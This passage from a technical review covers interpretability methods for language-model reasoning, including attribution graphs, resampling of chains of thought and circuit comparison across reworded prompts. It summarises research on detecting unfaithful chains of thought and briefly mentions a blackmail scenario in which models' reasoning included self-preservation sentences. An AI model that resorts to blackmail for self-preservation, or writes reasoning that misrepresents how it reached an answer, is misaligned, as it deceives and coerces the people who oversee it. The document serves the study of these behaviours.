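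The table doesn't show how much of the signal comes from circuits. When Zhao and colleagues removed the wiring statistics, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the statistics on feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3, and removing the general statistics lowered it to 89.6. The groups evidently overlap, since removing any one of them didn't lower the score by more than 4.2 points. But the wiring statistics, which come closest to describing a circuit, contributed least, and some of the others, such as the model's confidence, can be computed without a graph.

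The results so far are correlations, but Zhao and colleagues then used the graphs to repair individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. CRV flagged the faulty step, and the graph showed that a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

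These repairs show that a graph can lead researchers to a feature that matters for a particular error. They are individual cases, and Zhao and colleagues call them a proof of concept. In the multiplication example, the feature was very close to the output. Suppressing it may only have kept the model from starting the step with "Multiply", after which the rest of the model chose the right operation. The repair would then be useful but would explain little about why the model had ranked multiplication first.

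### Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful, which is a separate idea from the faithfulness of a circuit. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unfaithful chains of thought with attribution graphs. They used Zhao and colleagues' transcoders with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reasoning training either.

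Tracing every token of a long response takes too much memory, so their detector, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It selects tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or the predictions that follow. It then builds a small attribution graph for each sentence, and a neural network condenses each graph into a vector. A second set of vectors, taken from the model's ordinary hidden activations on the same sentences, represents the reasoning as written. CIE-Scorer links the sentences in each set into a larger graph by order and similarity, then measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

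On four sets of responses that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, CIE-Scorer was right 69% to 78% of the time, 3 to 12 percentage points better than the best alternative on each set. CRV ran out of memory on two of the sets. On the other two, it scored 68% on questions about common misconceptions and 63% on algebra problems, while CIE-Scorer scored 78% and 77%. Selecting tokens also cut peak memory use by about half.

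Shen and colleagues trained the networks that produce the vectors so that responses labelled faithful would have small distances and those labelled unfaithful would have large ones. The distance is therefore partly a learned prediction of the human labels, not a direct measurement of how far the text departs from the computation. The labels are also indirect, because annotators could not observe how the model reached its answer. They judged the responses by visible signs, such as steps that seemed to rationalise an answer already chosen.

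Shen and colleagues tested their detector by removing parts of it and measuring the loss of accuracy. This shows what the detector uses, but not what caused the model's answer. They did not intervene on the traced features. Doing so could help, because if a written step played no part in the answer, suppressing the features behind that step should leave the answer unchanged.

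## The objection that reasoning is spread over many tokens

A reasoning model may not work out its answer in any single forward pass. The answer can depend on thousands of earlier tokens, each generated in its own pass, so even a perfectly accurate attribution graph for the final answer could leave out most of the computation that produced it.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues that a single forward pass is too small a unit for analyzing models that take their own output as input. Its main example comes from the distilled reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front of the whole number doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the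 model suggested converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and eventually found the leading zero.

A graph for the "19" in the final answer would probably lead back to earlier copies of "19" in the text. A graph for the start of the thirteenth sentence might show why "Alternatively" was a likely word there. When the model wrote something else there, it usually got the answer wrong. Its success depended on which sentence it happened to write and on how it used that sentence over the next 50 sentences, and no single pass contains both.

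Sampling adds to the problem. Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about the same work, also titled *Thought Anchors*, that a reasoning model is not deterministic even though a neural network is. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that even a full account of one chain of thought is inadequate, because the same prompt could have produced many others. In a scenario that gives models an opportunity for blackmail, resampling showed that the sentences about self-preservation in some chains of thought had a negligible effect on the decision, though a reader might take them for the motive.

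### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues divide a chain of thought into sentences and test each one by having the model write the rest again. To test sentence 13, they keep the first 12 and sample 100 continuations, in which the model writes a new sentence 13 and everything after it. They sample another 100 continuations that start after the original sentence 13. Many of the new sentences mean much the same as the original, so they discard those continuations. They then compare the distributions of final answers in the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

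Suppose that 80% of the continuations with the original sentence end in 19 and 20% end in 20, and that the shares are 30% and 70% without it. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. If the shares were the same with and without the sentence, the divergence would be 0, even if the sentence contained useful arithmetic.

The researchers applied this test to 20 chains of thought from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that contained calculations.

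An older test, in which researchers cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once, ranks the calculations as more important. The two tests disagree because once the model has chosen a plan, the calculation is often almost certain to follow. Forcing an answer picks out the sentence that produces the number, while resampling picks out the sentence that made the number likely to appear. In the base-16 problem, forcing an answer missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion. An attribution graph for the final answer is likely to have the same bias, since it traces the answer to whatever text the last pass drew on.

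Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. In another experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery of the conflict (sentence 43) and to its explanation (sentence 66). They describe the pattern as a tentative circuit, though its parts are sentences rather than features.

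Blocking attention and resampling agree only loosely. Across the 20 chains of thought, the rank correlation between their measured effects averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Blocking attention to a whole sentence also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Resampling avoids this but takes much more compute. An average chain of thought in the study had 144 sentences, so testing all of them takes about 14,400 continuations.

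### Fitting a causal model to one chain of thought

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this cost by keeping the written text fixed. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the question and the model's output into units such as sentences. It deletes one unit, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit. After doing this for every unit, it fits a linear equation for each unit of output:

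log probability of the unit ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the earlier units that are present

If deleting the sentence that gives 419,430 lowers the average log probability of a later sentence from −0.2 to −0.9, the deleted sentence gets a weight of 0.7. A text with 150 units needs about 150 forward passes, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. They scored each method by deleting the units it ranked as most important for a given sentence and measuring how far the sentence's log probability fell. On school mathematics problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AttriCoT scored 231, the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* scored 196, and the model's own rankings scored 107 at best. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT scored only slightly higher than attention blocking, 277 to 274. The test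 also favours AttriCoT, which sets its weights in the same way, by deleting text and measuring log probability.

This method handles redundant text poorly. If a model writes 419,430 twice, deleting either copy may change little, so both get low weights even if the later text depends on one of them. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting units in pairs, which improved the scores only slightly. A linear equation cannot represent that either copy is enough.

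The weights suggest that models use the question at more than one stage. The question strongly influenced the first sentences and had less influence on those that followed, but its influence rose again between the middle of the output and about 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model is checking a result against the question at this stage. If so, rewording the question could affect the chain of thought both at the start and during checking.

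### Attribution graphs made of text

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) use the term "attribution graph" for something very different from the feature graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. The nodes in their graphs are tokens, or whole sentences when using tokens would take too much computation. Each edge runs from an earlier piece of text to a later one and summarises the model's entire computation between them, without showing any features, layers or attention heads.

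Their method, CAGE, starts from any existing technique that scores how much each earlier token influenced a new one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each new token add up to 1. It then traces influence back through the intermediate text. Suppose 0.2 of the influence on an answer comes directly from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.8 comes from an intermediate step. If 0.25 of the influence on that step came from the first sentence and 0.75 from the second, the first sentence's total influence on the answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 and the second's is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A method that counted only direct influence would miss the second sentence.

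Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum over paths to prune feature graphs. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models, which have no reasoning training, and two Qwen 3 models, which can reason at length. Following influence through the intermediate text improved the attributions by up to 40% on average. But CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't show that one sentence made another less likely, as when a model rules out an answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two newer methods of this kind. FlashTrace follows influence back through a limited number of intermediate steps, and VTRACE combines direct and indirect routes in one computation.

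Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. A text graph can show that "19" depends on "419,430", but not whether the model calculated "19" or recalled it.

### Extending circuit discovery through sampled text

Another reply is to keep looking for circuits of neurons, heads or features, but to score each part by its effect on the whole chain of thought. Sampling makes this difficult. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which relies on gradients to measure how the output responds to very small changes inside the model. The response is smooth within a forward pass. But if a small change raises the probability of "Alternatively" from 0.40 to 0.41, the software will usually draw the same token as before and occasionally a different one. The gradient through the draw is therefore zero almost everywhere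 and undefined where the drawn token changes.

The average result over many draws does change smoothly, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to estimate its gradient, known as the score-function or policy-gradient estimator. Let F be the result of a chain of thought, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of F is the sum of P(chain) × F over all possible chains. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

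gradient of average F = average of (F × gradient of log P(chain))

The log probability of a chain is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Each term comes from a forward pass over fixed text, so researchers can differentiate it as usual. A component gets a high score if strengthening it would make successful chains more likely.

The drawback is high variance. For example, a model might write "Alternatively" with probability 0.4, and always succeed when it does and always fail when it doesn't. If strengthening some component by one unit raises the log-odds of that word by 1, the true gradient is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the estimate, each successful chain contributes 0.6 and each failure contributes 0, averaging 0.24. But the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.29, which is larger than the gradient itself. Subtracting the average result, 0.4, from every F keeps the average contribution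 at 0.24 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.10.

A real chain of thought has thousands of tokens, and F multiplies the terms for all of them, including those that did not affect the answer. If these terms are uncorrelated and similar in size, the variance grows in proportion to the length of the chain, so a chain ten times as long needs about ten times as many samples for the same precision. EAP-IG needs even more samples because it averages gradients at several points, and each point needs its own samples because it changes what the model is likely to write. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that five points worked better than two.

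The combination with EAP-IG, which would score every connection in the model, was first proposed without an experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, tested a similar method that scores individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features. To reduce noise, they average gradients along a path from zero to each component's normal value, then average the scores over a set of questions.

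Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on two instruction-tuned models without R1's kind of reasoning training. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, switching off the highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82% to 11%, while switching off random neurons reduced it to 79%. Strengthening the highest-scoring neurons raised accuracy only to 85%. Li and colleagues take the large drop as a sign that single neurons have several roles, so it is weak evidence that these neurons are specific to reasoning.

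They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Scaling neurons chosen for their effect on response length shortened its average response from about 2,800 to 1,800 tokens, and accuracy rose from 73% to 79%. In a separate test, they strengthened neurons they had identified in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, and the distilled model's accuracy on the school problems rose from 75% to 78%. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning training reuses much of what a model already has.

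The estimator can therefore find components that matter to a whole chain of thought, but Li and colleagues did not score any connections, so they did not find a circuit. The estimate also describes only small changes, and a small change early in a chain of thought can lead to different text from that point on. Where this happens often, it may be more reliable to remove a component and sample whole new responses, as Hu and colleagues did with the hesitation features. That requires a new set of responses for each component or group tested.

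### Editing the chain of thought

If a model's answer depended closely on each token of its chain of thought, damaging the chain should often change the answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by editing the chains of thought of nine reasoning models. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all the models had solved, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each chain at five points, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a paraphrase of everything so far.

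The models mostly recovered from the edits. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer on nearly every problem, though early edits did more harm and the smallest model was the least robust. When a passage about slavery was inserted in the middle of a solution, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. Such expressions of doubt became more common after most edits and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

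So the answer to these problems did not depend on one exact sequence of tokens. But von Recum and colleagues chose problems that every model could already solve, and such problems probably have several routes to the answer. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model often got wrong, and on those a single sentence could decide the outcome.

Recovery also depended more on the model than on the text it was continuing. The strong reasoning model QwQ-32B continued chains of thought from the 1.5B distilled model after an edit 30% of the way through, and on 97% of problems most of its continuations reached the right answer. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's text, the figure was 67%, about the same as the 65% for its own text.

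Changes of style had a more consistent effect than errors did. About 15% of sentences in an unedited chain of thought express doubt. After a paraphrase, about 8% of the sentences the model went on to write did so, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The chain of thought became about 60% shorter in three of the distilled R1 models but more than tripled in length in two other models. The loss of doubt fits Hu and colleagues' graph for "Wait", in which earlier hesitation words directly promoted another one. A paraphrase that removes those words takes away some of the circuit's input but leaves the mathematics intact.

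Adding "Wait" after an edit can help a model recover. On the logic problems, it raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 21 percentage points when the edit, made 10% of the way through the reasoning, was the start of an unrelated chain of thought. For most other edits, the gain was under 3 points.

Style seems to matter less when a model is trained on paraphrased text from the start. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports training a base model on chains of thought from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Paraphrasing the chains of thought before training made little difference to mathematical performance, so the original wording probably didn't carry much hidden information about the solutions. The drop that von Recum and colleagues found may instead come from the model imitating a more confident style partway through a problem.

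### How the answer draws on the chain of thought

The last few passes, in which the model states its answer, are easier to study because the chain of thought is complete by then. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Making them skip the chain of thought reduced accuracy on competition mathematics by about 10%. When the models reasoned first, the focus of certain attention heads in the middle layers moved along the chain of thought as the model wrote its answer, often stopping near words such as "wait".

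One of these heads helped explain a mistake. The 1.5B model was simplifying a polynomial and stated, without justification, that the constant term C was 0. Attention from this statement, averaged over all heads, went mostly to nearby words, but this middle-layer head attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was 0 and could be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had confused the two terms.

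Attention to a word doesn't prove that the word affected the answer, so they also used patching. They wrote pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They let the model reason about both and aligned the two texts token by token. They then replaced the activation at the token that stated the result in one chain of thought with the activation at the matching token in the other. This moved the model's preference up to about halfway to the other answer. In later layers, patching that token had less effect and patching the tokens just before the answer had more, which suggests that attention heads in the middle layers carry the result from the first position to the second.

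These questions are so simple that the answer appears almost word for word in the chain of thought. The effect was larger when the formatting around the two copies matched. The experiment therefore mostly shows how a model copies a result it has already written. Zhang and colleagues did not trace the copying circuit, but an attribution graph that includes attention would be well suited to tracing it, because the copying happens in a single forward pass.

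### Whether the two approaches compete

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers can study a chain of thought. Attribution graphs address the model's internal mechanisms, resampling addresses the distribution of chains the model might write, and AttriCoT and CAGE address the dependencies within the one chain it did write. Most findings at one level are compatible with those at another. For example, sentence 13 can be decisive for the answer even if a graph for the final "19" shows only copying.

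The approaches do conflict when someone uses the circuit behind one token to explain a model's success on a long problem. The objection is largely right here, because the last forward pass may only repeat a result that came from much earlier choices. The objection is weaker for behaviours that recur. A model can write "Wait" in any of thousands of passes, but Hu and colleagues could suppress it by removing the same features from all of them, so a behaviour spread over many tokens can still have a mechanism that operates within single passes.

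Trace-level methods can also help researchers decide which part of a trace to graph. Resampling identified sentence 13 as decisive but could not show which features led the model to introduce decimal numbers. An attribution graph for the first tokens of that sentence might show them. Researchers could then suppress those features and resample the rest of the trace to see whether the answers change. Shen and colleagues already trace only selected tokens, though for a different purpose. Comparing circuits between prompts would be harder, because a reworded question may lead to a chain of thought with no counterpart to sentence 13.

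## What inserting or reordering tokens does to a graph

Attribution graphs are difficult to compare even when the prompt is one sentence and the model answers without a chain of thought. Each node belongs to one token position, so an extra word can change its label. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and prune the graph separately for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the same steps for a model that handles images as well as text. Some differences between two graphs therefore reflect a change in the model's computation, while others come only from how researchers label and select the nodes.

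### Matching nodes between prompts

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) writes a node as a pair (i, t), where i is the feature and t is the token position. If the same feature is active on "Dallas" in two prompts, but "Dallas" is the eighth token in one and the ninth in the other, the feature is a different node in each graph.

In a hypothetical example, a pruned graph has ten nodes, each with a different feature. Adding a one-token word at the front of the prompt moves every token after it one position later. The new graph has eleven nodes. Eight have features from the original graph, each one position later, and three have new features. If researchers count a match only when the same feature appears at the same position, the graphs share no nodes and their Jaccard overlap is 0. If they match by feature alone, the graphs share 8 of 13 distinct features, an overlap of about 0.62.

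Friedman and Song's tool, which pools graphs for several phrasings of one fact, tracks features instead of nodes for this reason. But matching by feature discards information. A "Texas" feature that is active on "Dallas" in one prompt and on the last word in another counts as shared, although it may have a different role in each.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model without reasoning training, and matched features regardless of their position in the prompt. They wrote five phrasings for each of 97 items in four domains, such as cities for which the model has to name the state capital. The average feature overlap between phrasings was 0.47 for cities and between 0.29 and 0.36 for books, products and paintings, well above chance in every domain. For cities, it was 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in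 late ones.

Birardi and Paulo present these figures as overlap between phrasings, but the comparison seems to vary the city as well as the wording. The figure for cities is an average over 1,225 pairs, exactly the number that 50 cities can form. Changing only the wording might give a higher overlap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also finds that graphs for one concept vary between prompts but share a core of features.

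Birardi and Paulo also repeated the comparison between Dallas and Oakland that Lindsey and colleagues made in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Gemma-2-2B, the two graphs shared 148 of 265 distinct features (56%). Of the shared features, 119 had the same role in both graphs and carried about half the total influence on the output. Another 15 switched from promoting "Austin" to promoting "Sacramento". But this pair ranked around the 93rd percentile for similarity among pairs of US cities, so the best-known example makes the graphs look more stable than they usually are.

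Counting shared nodes also gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strongly active one, which can be misleading. In their main experiment, Friedman and Song kept the prompt fixed and edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change one fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. All the positions lined up, yet 94% of the nodes in the edited model's graph were new. As a control, they measured how much activations changed on prompts about facts they had not edited. Only 14% of the nodes in the edited model's graph had increased in activation by more than the 99th percentile of those changes. Comparing graphs of reworded prompts requires a similar baseline.

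### Why it matters where the word goes

These language models use causal masking, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because only attention heads carry information between positions, adding a word at the end of a prompt cannot change any activation before it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks this directly in five Pythia models, which have no reasoning training. The original and corrupted prompts had the same first 17 tokens, and the attribution scores at those positions were exactly zero in all 75 runs.

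The graph can still change when a word is added at the end, because the new word takes over the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. The nodes at that position are new, and its attention heads may attend to the earlier tokens differently. A "Texas" feature on the "Dallas" token keeps its activation and its edges to other nodes on the old tokens, but its influence on the output may fall so far that pruning removes it.

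A word added at the front or in the middle can change every position after it, most directly through attention. The weights that a head assigns to the available tokens must add up to 1, so any weight on a new token comes from the others. Suppose a head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.8 and "state" a weight of 0.2, and an inserted word then takes 0.5. If the underlying scores of the old tokens stay the same, their weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1. With v for the information that the head carries from each token, its output changes as follows:

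before: 0.8 v(Dallas) + 0.2 v(state)

after: 0.5 × [0.8 v(Dallas) + 0.2 v(state)] + 0.5 v(new word)

Every edge from "Dallas" through this head is now half as strong. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) similarly describes the effect of inserted punctuation as a rescaling of the attention output plus a shift, and finds that it occurs mainly in the first layer.

An inserted word can also change the scores themselves by changing the distances between tokens. Many models, including Gemma-2 and Pythia, encode position by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare. The score between a receiving token at position d and a source token at position s is then

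x_d^T W_Q R^(d−s) W_K^T x_s

where x_d and x_s are the two residual streams, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and R^(d−s) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. A word at the front moves all the original tokens together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. A word in the middle adds one to the distance between each token before it and each token after it. GPT-2 instead adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so even a word at the front changes the input at every later token.

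Reordering tokens changes which other tokens the model can use when it processes each one. If a prompt names Mary before John, the model can use "Mary" when it processes "John", but not the other way round. *PARTREP* (2026) cites research linking this asymmetry to models' sensitivity to the order of premises and answer options.

One remedy is to give the model the prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered without reasoning, this helped in 47 of 70 tests and never hurt. When they did reason, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. The paper also notes that models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request. A chain of thought that restates the question might therefore reduce the effect of word order in the same way.

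### Adding one word to a question

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how adding one irrelevant word to a prompt changes a model's answers and attribution graphs. They used 300 questions each from ARC-Easy (elementary science), GSM8K (math word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects). In the main experiment, they added a word to the end of each question and required the model to answer in a single token. The word was polite, such as "please", random, such as "banana", or insulting, with three levels of severity. A separate test let the models answer freely.

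The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sets, for the original questions and for those with a random word.

| Model | One token, original | One token, random word | Free-form, original | Free-form, random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 60.3 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 45.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 19.5 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
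| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 30.4 | 38.2 | 34.3 |

When Gemma-2-2B had to answer in one token, adding random words reduced its accuracy by 36% relative to the original questions, and adding polite words reduced it by 19%. But a one-token answer is an unusual test, especially for problems with several steps. Gemma got only 1.3% of the GSM8K problems right even without an added word.

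The effect was much weaker when the models could answer freely. Across seven models and five kinds of added word, 24 of 35 changes in accuracy were statistically significant with one-token answers, but only 4 of 35 were with free-form answers. Much of the harm from an added word may therefore come from disrupting the format. A model that has to answer right after "banana" may treat the word as part of the text it should continue.

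Shimgekar and colleagues also varied the position of the insulting words. In Gemma-2-2B, such words lowered accuracy by 31% to 36% at the end of the question and by 12% to 16% in the middle. At the front, the effect ranged from a 2% gain to a 10% loss. A word at the front can affect more positions, but the position from which the model predicts its answer matters most. In the Pythia experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that position had 64% to 74% of the attribution. Other models followed a different pattern. Qwen2.5-7B lost 20% of its accuracy when the most offensive words came first and 9% when they came last.

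Irrelevant tokens can also help. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* found that long runs of punctuation or separators improved performance, particularly on reasoning tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports gains from filler tokens, and finds that different models benefit from different fillers. It does not attribute the gains to extra computation alone, because inserting tokens also changes positions and attention patterns.

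### Whether the added word redirects the computation

Shimgekar and colleagues drew attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B to see what changed inside the models. They limited each graph to 1,024 feature nodes and did no further pruning. For each question, they normalised the activations within each graph and measured how much each node's activation varied across the added words. They called the quarter of nodes that varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant".

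On ARC-Easy, adding random words raised the average activation of variant nodes by 155% and their influence on the output by 55%, while the activation of core nodes fell by 32%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words may redirect computation from stable reasoning pathways to ones that are sensitive to wording.

The way Shimgekar and colleagues chose the nodes makes this hard to establish. A "banana" feature is inactive on the original question and active once the prompt includes "banana", so it varies a lot, joins the variant group and raises that group's average. Most of the top features they list are of this kind. In Gemma, for example, the same "banana" feature was the most active for random words on all three example questions, and the same "please" feature was the most active for polite words.

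Influence is a fairer test because it was not used to choose the nodes. Averaged over the three question sets, it changed by 49% in variant nodes, 45% in randomly chosen nodes and 40% in core nodes. The differences between node types are much smaller than for activation, which changed by 202%, 122% and 41%, respectively. On MMLU, random words lowered the influence of variant nodes by 19%, but this change was not significant.

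The 155% increase, from 0.051 to 0.130, is also small relative to the variation in the data, with an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations. None of the falls in core nodes under random words was significant. Across all word types and question sets, 16 of the 30 changes in core activation and influence were not significant.

Normalisation could produce some of these falls by itself. Suppose two features have activations of 6 and 4, and normalisation divides each by the graph's total, giving 0.6 and 0.4. If an added word brings in a feature with an activation of 10, the normalised values fall to 0.3 and 0.2, although the two features' activations haven't changed.

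Causal masking makes this kind of explanation likely. The added word came at the end, so every feature on the question had exactly the same activation as before. A fall in core activation can only have come from the normalisation, the limit on the number of nodes, or positions at or after the new word. The graphs show that the models represent the added word. Researchers could test whether that representation causes wrong answers by suppressing the "banana" feature and seeing whether accuracy recovers, but Shimgekar and colleagues did no interventions of this kind.

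### Swapping two names

The indirect-object task gives a cleaner test of reordering, because two names can be swapped without changing what the model has to do. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt with ACC++, a method that needs only one forward pass and no transcoders or patching. ACC++ traces what caused each head to attend where it did, whereas ordinary attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given.

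The method starts from the attention score between a receiving token d and a source token s. This score is x_d^T Ω x_s, where Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition of Ω splits the score into a sum over channels:

score = sum over k of (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Each channel k raises the score when the receiving token's vector points partly along u_k and the source token's vector points partly along v_k. σ_k sets how much that match counts. Researchers can split the score further into what each earlier model component contributes through each channel. Franco and colleagues call each of these contributions a signal.

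ACC++ estimates how much each signal raises a head's attention weight, then removes signals one at a time, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges into that head. The procedure then repeats for the heads that sent them. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the resulting circuits have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so it leaves out much of what a transcoder graph is designed to show.

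Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In one order, the right answer is the name mentioned first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other, it is the name mentioned second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by the Jaccard overlap of their edges and channels, ignoring token positions.

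The effect of swapping the names differed among the three models Franco and colleagues compared, none of which is a reasoning model. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording, with little sign of a consistent split by order. Gemma-2-2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by either. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads and MLPs were in each circuit, so much of the difference between circuits lies in the information that passes between components.

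In GPT-2, this difference is clearest at head 9 in layer 9, which moves the correct name to the end of the prompt. The head appears in the typical circuit for both orders, but the signals that determine its attention from the last token have partly opposite directions in the two cases. In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and the match draws attention to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the circuit uses more general cues, such as a token that repeats or mirrors an earlier part of the sentence.

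Causal masking may help explain why the circuits differ. The model processes "Kelly" after "Jack and", so it can mark "Kelly" as the second item. In the other example, it processes "Justin" before any second name appears, so nothing at that position can show that "Justin" is the first of a pair.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In a larger test, such descriptions distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The two example prompts differ in wording as well as order, although wording had little effect on how GPT-2's circuits grouped.

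Franco and colleagues tested a smaller prompt change on Pythia, comparing a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". The circuits were highly similar, but head 5 in layer 4 acts on the final "to" only in the second prompt, which contains an extra "to". Franco and colleagues suggest that the head helps identify which "to" introduces the recipient.

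They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts across the four languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLPs took part in every language, but some signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so in this model swapping the names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

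Circuits also differed more between less closely related languages. The correlation between circuit distance and linguistic distance was 0.83 when linguistic distance was measured by syntax and 0.88 when it was measured by language family. Gemma-2-2B showed similar correlations, though its circuits grouped by language rather than by name order. Four languages form only six pairs, so Franco and colleagues treat this result as suggestive too.

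### Keeping track of positions

Franco and colleagues kept token positions when tracing circuits and dropped them only for the comparison. Most automatic circuit discovery methods drop positions earlier, by adding up each connection's scores over all positions before choosing which connections to keep. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it appears useless. A connection that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though it has the largest effect at any one position.

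They measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Changing whether positive and negative scores could cancel altered 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%. Using a different sample of prompts with the same method altered only 4%. Ranking connections by their largest score instead of their total also altered about 17%.

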